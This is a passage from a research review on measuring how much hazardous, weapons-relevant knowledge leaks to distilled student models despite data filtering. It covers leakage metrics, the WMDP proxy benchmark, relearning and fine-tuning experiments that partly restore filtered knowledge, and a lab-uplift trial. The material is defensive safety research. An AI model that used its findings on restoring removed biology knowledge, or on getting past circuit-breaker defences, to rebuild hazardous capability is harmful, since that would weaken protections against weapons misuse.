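Relearning curves can show that one student has a head start over another, but not how much that student knows. Two studies of pretraining have found more informative units for measuring knowledge. Neither study involves distillation, but an experimenter could use the same units for a distilled student.

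Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied what happens when a developer fails to label some of the unwanted text. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted domain. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. For some of the text known to be harmless, the model trains with those weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. All other text can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the unwanted knowledge.

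They tested this on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, written in English and translated into Spanish by a language model. Spanish was the unwanted domain. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, then measured how much Spanish the model still knew after they deleted the reserved weights.

To answer this, they trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. Each model gave one point on a curve that relates the amount of Spanish in the training data to the loss on Spanish text. For any other model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They define leakage as

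leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With an ordinary filter, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model trains in the usual way on any Spanish text the filter misses.

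Leakage here is a ratio, while elsewhere in this subject it means a difference in scores, so it helps to call the ratio's numerator "equivalent exposure". In models with 64 million parameters, the ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% unlabelled text. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that their method will improve with scale, though even the largest of these models was tiny.

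Equivalent exposure is easy to understand and uses the same unit for any text domain. It also accounts for diminishing returns from more training text. The first million tokens of Spanish lower the loss far more than the hundredth million does, so equal differences in loss can correspond to very different amounts of text.

### What Wikipedia biology adds

Spanish stories are easy to label, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a domain that is harder to separate from others. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology, 3.7% of the text, as unwanted. An existing classifier gave each article a single topic, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry.

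They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each model, they estimated how much compute an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives the saving as a percentage, which is negative where the unfiltered model would need more compute. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's biology loss.

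| Method | Compute saved, biology | Compute saved, neighbouring subjects | Compute saved, general topics | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |

The strict filter made the model much worse at neighbouring subjects, but hardly any worse at biology than the weak filter did. The model apparently learned most of its biology from biology articles and little from the surrounding subjects. But even with the strict filter, it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 4% of the compute. Much of that ability probably comes from knowing English in general, which helps it predict any article.

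The relearning figures also show that a weaker model can look more secure. The model trained with selective gradient masking was slightly worse at general topics than the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with less-trained versions of the filtered models that matched it on general topics. In that comparison, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model.

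### Leakage as lost compute

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in early 2026. The researchers labelled individual medical tokens, replaced them with a placeholder, and excluded them from the training loss. They report that this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000 in their largest model. Deleting whole documents slowed it by a factor of about 30. They calculate the slowdown as

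slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. (The paper's appendix inverts this ratio.) The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. A related version, which could read medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, named bullying and social media as causes of botulism.

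The 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure the compute needed to put the medical knowledge back, because restoring knowledge to a model that already understands English takes far less than learning the language and the subject together. When the researchers fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed about 13 times as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU did.

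The figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. The models in the main experiments had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown implies a comparison with an unfiltered model much smaller than any of these, whose loss the researchers could only estimate by extending the line. The slowdown is clearly large, but its exact size is less certain than the figure suggests.

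### Converting a distilled student's score

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much medical knowledge leaks from an unfiltered teacher. A student trains on the teacher's soft labels for 500 million tokens of text, from which a screen has removed everything medical. A control student trains in the same way with a clean teacher. The numbers here are made up. On medical articles, the control has a loss of 4.00 and the unfiltered teacher's student has a loss of 3.80, so leakage is 0.20, which is hard to interpret without another number to compare it with.

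To convert it into exposure, the experimenter trains more control students, adding a known amount of ordinary medical text to each one's training data.

| Medical text added to the control's training | Loss on medical articles |
|---|---|
| None | 4.00 |
| 1 million tokens | 3.90 |
| 3 million tokens | 3.75 |
| 10 million tokens | 3.50 |

A loss of 3.80 lies two-thirds of the way from 3.90 to 3.75. Interpolating in a straight line, as Shilov and colleagues did, gives

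1 million + (0.10 / 0.15) × 2 million ≈ 2.3 million tokens

The student learned as much from its teacher's probabilities as it would have learned from 2.3 million tokens of medical text. A developer could compare this directly with the number of medical tokens that a pretraining filter misses. If the filter missed 1% of the 100 million medical tokens in the original data, it let through 1 million, so distillation would have undone more of the filtering than the filter's errors did.

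The choice of denominator is less obvious. Shilov and colleagues used the amount of unlabelled Spanish the model had read, but the distilled student has read no medical text. One option is the teacher's own exposure, which would give 2.3% if the teacher had trained on all 100 million tokens. Another is the amount of transfer data, which gives about 4,700 tokens of equivalent exposure per million tokens of distillation. The second figure is more useful for predicting the effect of more transfer data, but only if leakage grows steadily. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* reports sudden jumps, which are a reason to doubt that it does.

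The compute scale needs a different curve. Loss usually falls as a power of compute, L = a · C^(−β), so the compute needed to move from one loss to another changes by a factor of

(higher loss / lower loss)^(1/β)

If unfiltered models have β = 0.05 on medical text, leakage reduces the slowdown from filtering by a factor of (4.00 / 3.80)²⁰, or about 2.8. Suppose an unfiltered model trained with the same compute as the students would have a loss of 2.80. Filtering then slowed the control by a factor of (4.00 / 2.80)²⁰, or about 1,250. The unfiltered teacher's student is slowed by a factor of about 450, so distillation has undone some of the effect of filtering, but most of it remains.

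The compute scale is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the same leak would correspond to a compute factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Estimating β also requires a series of unfiltered models, whereas the exposure scale needs only a few extra control students. Equivalent exposure is therefore probably the better choice for a distillation experiment.

Both conversions start from average loss, which can fall when a student picks up the style of medical writing without learning any facts. The experimenter can check for this by giving all the students a medical exam and converting the scores in the same way. If the leak is equivalent to 2.3 million tokens by loss but only 200,000 by exam score, most of what leaked was probably style. However, this check needs fairly large models. In the medical filtering experiments, models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters did so badly on exams,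 even without filtering, that their scores could not be used to measure what filtering had removed.

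## How far the results hold for weapons-relevant knowledge

Nobody appears to have measured how much weapons-relevant knowledge a filtered student gains from a teacher that hasn't been trained to suppress it. Applying the results so far to that case means relying on a proxy, either invented facts or a stand-in domain. The table lists seven ways planted facts differ from real weapons-relevant knowledge, and the direction in which each would probably distort the measured leakage.

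| Property | Planted facts | Weapons-relevant knowledge | Likely error in the proxy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from permitted science | Connected only to one another | Overlaps with ordinary biology and chemistry | Understates leakage | Argued, with mixed evidence from filtering |
| Redundancy | A number of exposures that the experimenter chose | Anything from one source to thousands | Understates for common facts, overstates for rare ones | Argued |
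| Facts, procedures and tacit skill | Short answers | Long procedures, some of which people learn by hand | Overstates the practical effect | One trial measured the gap between tests and practice |
| How the teacher learned it | Usually a short burst of fine-tuning | Pretraining | Overstates leakage | Side effects of fine-tuning measured, effect on leakage argued |
| Refusal training | The teacher answers freely | The teacher often refuses | Overstates for on-topic text, unclear for soft labels | Argued |
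| Model scale | Mostly small models | Much larger models | Probably understates leakage | Argued |
| Ease of screening | Invented names and a complete list of facts | Ordinary technical words and a disputed boundary | Understates leakage through screened text | Failure of a screen measured once, effect on leakage argued |

No row rests on a direct comparison, because no experiment has measured the leakage of both kinds of knowledge.

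### Exposure, refusals and scale

In a real technical subject, some facts appear in thousands of documents and others in only one. Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. A planted fact with 100 exposures would therefore overstate the leakage of a detail from a single source. It would probably understate the leakage of textbook facts, because a teacher can express those in many more ways and a screen will miss some of them.

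The teacher also learns the two kinds of knowledge at different times. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, points out that models learn about TOFU's invented authors only through fine-tuning, but learn much of the WMDP material during pretraining. Fine-tuned models tend to include planted facts in unrelated answers, so these facts probably leak more than knowledge from pretraining.

A commercial model often refuses questions about weapons, so its text contains refusals where text from a teacher that knows about Bresk would contain facts. The commercial model can still have the knowledge, though, and multiple-choice questions rarely trigger refusals. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared four open models and found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions, and that the other three refused none. Refusal training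 may make little difference to what leaks if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary documents instead of its replies to prompts.

Refusals can also hide a leak. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that students inherit refusal policies, and in the experiments with trigger phrases, students could pick up a refusal habit from soft labels. A student that had acquired both the knowledge and the refusals could score near zero on free recall, but a relearning test would be less likely to miss the knowledge.

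Most of the proxy experiments use small models because large ones take too much compute to train repeatedly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine because its researchers couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. *DETER* (2026), which trains models against medical text during pretraining, goes up to about a billion parameters and cautions that its trends may not extend to hazardous knowledge or larger models. In the medical experiments, filtering became more effective with scale, as filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones. This also means a large filtered student has more to gain from its teacher.

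### WMDP is also a proxy

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, deliberately left the most dangerous material out of their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) questions. Their experts wrote about precursors, which somebody would have to learn first; neighbours, which resemble the dangerous material but are less sensitive; and components, which are parts of a larger whole. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, but the release in common use has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

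This design makes low scores more informative than high ones. A model that fails questions about precursor knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, but a model that answers them may be unable to combine what it knows into something dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the chemistry questions don't test whether a model would help someone interactively or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. If a distilled student gains nothing on a large enough set of WMDP questions, that is fairly good evidence that little leaked. A ten-point gain would show that some knowledge leaked, but not that the knowledge was dangerous.

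To check whether their public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two open models before and after unlearning, and each time accuracy was similar on the public and private questions. On the public questions, unlearning cut one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%.

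This evidence is useful, but there isn't much of it. With 122 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 4 points. The unlearning method also removed introductory virology, so it could have lowered both scores even if they depended on different facts. Leakage might raise the two scores unequally. For example, if a screen removed explicit statements about weapons but let ordinary virology through, a student could improve on the public questions but not on the private ones.

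Models can also guess many of the answers. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a student that learned only this habit would appear to have gained 21 points over random guessing. The paper therefore introduces two stricter versions of the test. The first drops every question that three other models guessed from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. Instead, the score depends on the probability the model gives to each answer separately.

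### The case for trusting harmless proxies

Supporters of proxies can point out that distillation doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. For example, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on text in which they had changed every "the" to "tha", and the error passed to students trained on its probabilities. The equations that let a student recover a linear teacher's weights have the same solution whether the labels stand for frost and hail or for something dangerous. If a planted fact and a hazardous one changed the teacher's probabilities by the same amounts at the same positions, the student's training updates would be identical.

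But training on invented facts and training on hazardous ones might change the teacher's output probabilities very differently. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, sampled text and soft labels passed on exam performance about equally well, but only soft labels passed on much of a refusal habit. How much gets through, and by which channel, therefore depends on how training changed the teacher's outputs. The argument from mechanics suggests only that a route carrying invented facts could also carry hazardous ones. It doesn't let us convert 20 points of leakage about Bresk into a figure for weapons-relevant knowledge.

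With planted facts, the experimenter also knows exactly which answers the teacher learned and can shuffle them for a control. A failed experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows how much this matters. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers that accompany WMDP with false information, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of training. They expected this to make a filtered model even more ignorant, but its WMDP score often rose.

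False documents can't teach correct facts if the falsification works, so the researchers suspect that biology-like text raised the models' scores by helping them exploit patterns in the questions. A teacher's text could do the same for a student, and the higher score would look like leakage. When the facts are random pairs of people and cities, the shuffled-answer control would remove this effect. For a real subject, the nearest equivalent would be a control teacher trained on falsified documents, although writing consistent false documents is harder than shuffling a list.

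### Rebuilding knowledge from permitted science

The strongest reason to doubt that planted facts are a good guide to weapons-relevant knowledge is that a student can't work them out from general knowledge. Knowing about farming, for example, won't help it work out when the invented Tovin lost its quinces. But a student that knows ordinary biology and chemistry might need only a few hints to work out something that a filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

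Filtering training data would hardly work if models could easily rebuild the missing weapons-relevant knowledge from the remaining text. *Deep Ignorance*, the best test of this, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The model trained on unfiltered text scored above 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9% from a shorter final phase. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, while their scores on general tests hardly changed.

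These models therefore could not rebuild the tested knowledge from ordinary science alone. However, the researchers chose to remove too much text rather than too little, so they also removed some harmless text on neighbouring subjects. The models were also weaker than many other open models of their size, and a stronger model might infer more from the same text.

Chen and colleagues achieved a smaller reduction at Anthropic. Their filter lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on weapons-related WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, since

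(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The other two-thirds could come from documents the filter missed, from permitted science or from test-taking skill, and the experiment can't separate these sources. A leakage experiment would also have little to detect, because a student that recovered everything the filter had removed would gain only 2.9 points. Without pairing, an experimenter would need about 4,100 questions for the usual 80% chance of detecting that gain, which is more than the common release of WMDP contains.

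At a larger scale, Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. In the four-model comparison, gpt-oss-120b answered 86.3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, almost the same as the best model's 86.4%. A large model may be able to rebuild what a filter removes, or the filter may have missed too many documents. Developers often don't report how much they removed, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

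Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering builds durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering works better for broad domains than for narrower behaviours. The stand-ins, medicine and Korean, are whole domains, whereas weapons-relevant knowledge may be closer to a niche within sciences that the student is allowed to learn. If so, stand-in experiments understate how much a student could do with a few leaked fragments.

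*Deep Ignorance* gives a reason to think that even fragments of leaked knowledge matter. The researchers had a language model write questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to random guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A student that saw the same facts in its teacher's text could probably use them too.

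The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. This made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given documents.

A handful of sentences that slip past a screen might teach a student model particular facts, but would be very unlikely to restore everything the filter removed. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, in two passes through papers from the same collection that the WMDP questions came from. Their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the scores at all.

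This comparison is limited because a student might learn more per token from a teacher that states facts plainly than from a research paper, and because the experiment used no soft labels. The researchers claim only that filtering resists tampering, and they expect that enough good data would overcome the filtering.

### Screens on real documents

Proxy experiments may also make text screening look more effective than it is. Before filtering any pretraining data, Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on their synthetic examples, which were written by language models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A large model with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

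The ranking of the filters reversed on real pretraining data. Filtering with the small fine-tuned classifier lowered the trained model's score on weapons-related questions, while a two-step filter that also used the large model slightly raised it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples conveyed what counts as harmful better than written instructions did.

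The proposed check of a Bresk screen against 1,000 sentences that state planted facts could have a similar problem. A screen that catches 98% of those sentences may catch a smaller share of the facts that the teacher mentions in passing on a page about something else.

The mismatch might be smaller for distillation than for pretraining, because in distillation a model also writes the text being screened. But Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents answered direct questions, and a teacher writing about a permitted science would mention sensitive material less openly. Experts might also disagree about whether to remove a given sentence, whereas for planted facts the experimenter decides the boundary in advance.

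### From test scores to laboratory work

Procedures are harder to acquire than single facts. Suppose a student has learned 40% of the facts in a subject, at random, and a task requires five of them. The chance that the student has all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The student might deduce a missing step from general knowledge, which would raise that figure, but somebody would still have to carry out the task by hand.

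*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of how much language models help with hands-on work. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus.

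The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Models of that generation had already outscored experts on some written biology tests.

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

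Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers warn against treating the results as a worst case, because models and people's skill at using them are both improving.

The trial compared having a capable model with having none. The difference in effect between two student models ten points apart on WMDP would probably be much smaller, and no laboratory trial of realistic size could detect it. Detecting even a 1.4-fold increase from 6.6% with 80% probability would take about 1,600 people per group. A leakage score is therefore evidence about what a student model knows, and claims about what people could do with that model need a different kind of evidence.

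### A sequence of tests

Researchers could check how far proxies can be trusted by running the same leakage experiment on increasingly realistic material. They should keep the models, channels, temperatures and amount of transfer data as similar as possible at each step, so that a change in the result comes from the change in material.

| Step | Material | What it adds | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
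| 1 | Invented facts | An exact count of the facts that leaked | Whether permitted knowledge fills the gaps |
| 2 | A stand-in domain, such as medicine | Neighbouring subjects and a blurred boundary | Whether a niche within a science behaves like a whole domain |
| 3 | A public hazard benchmark, such as WMDP | Knowledge close to the real concern | Whether more sensitive knowledge leaks in the same way |
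| 4 | Restricted expert tests | Sensitive questions and long answers that experts mark | Whether a leak helps anyone in practice |

Much of the preparation for the third step is already done. *Deep Ignorance* released models of the same size, including an unfiltered one and several with different filters. An experimenter could use the unfiltered model as the teacher and two of the filtered ones as the clean teacher and the student. The student should answer the two stricter versions of the questions as well as the originals, since a gain that appears only when it can see all the options may come from skill at taking the test rather than from knowledge.

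The fourth step needs a secure setting and experts who are authorized to handle the material. They would test a few finished students, such as those trained using the best screen, with and without soft labels, and publish only the scores. Nobody working on the first three steps would need to see the test questions.

The simplest form of agreement would be the same ranking of channels at every step. If soft labels on screened text leaked more than the screened text alone about Bresk, medicine, WMDP and the restricted questions, a developer would have good reason to expect the same of other hazardous knowledge. But with only three channels, a match could easily be luck. Raw text will usually leak most because it contains the answers, so only the order of the other two is in doubt. If both orders were equally likely, the three later steps would all match the first one time in eight. Ranking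 all six combinations of channel and transfer data, or several screens and temperatures, would be a stricter test.

If the ranking were stable, developers could use harmless material to choose a screen or a temperature, but not to estimate how much leaks. To see whether harmless material can also predict the amount, the experimenter would compare the share recovered at each step. The harmless experiments could serve as a rough forecast if soft labels recovered 10% of the directly trained student's gain for invented facts, 12% for medicine and 11% for WMDP, but not if the WMDP figure were 45%, even if the ranking held.

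Different results across domains would help to locate the cause of a leak. Suppose screened text leaked almost nothing about Bresk but a good deal about medicine and the subjects WMDP tests. The screen might have missed statements, or the student might have combined hints with what it already knew. The experimenter could have experts remove every statement and hint they found in the accepted text, then distil again. If the leak disappeared, it came from the text's meaning. If it persisted, either the experts had missed something or the teacher's word choices were carrying the knowledge.

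The existing comparisons of channels differ in much more than their subject, so a reasonable first step would be to use the same design and models on both invented facts and medicine before anyone tests hazardous material.
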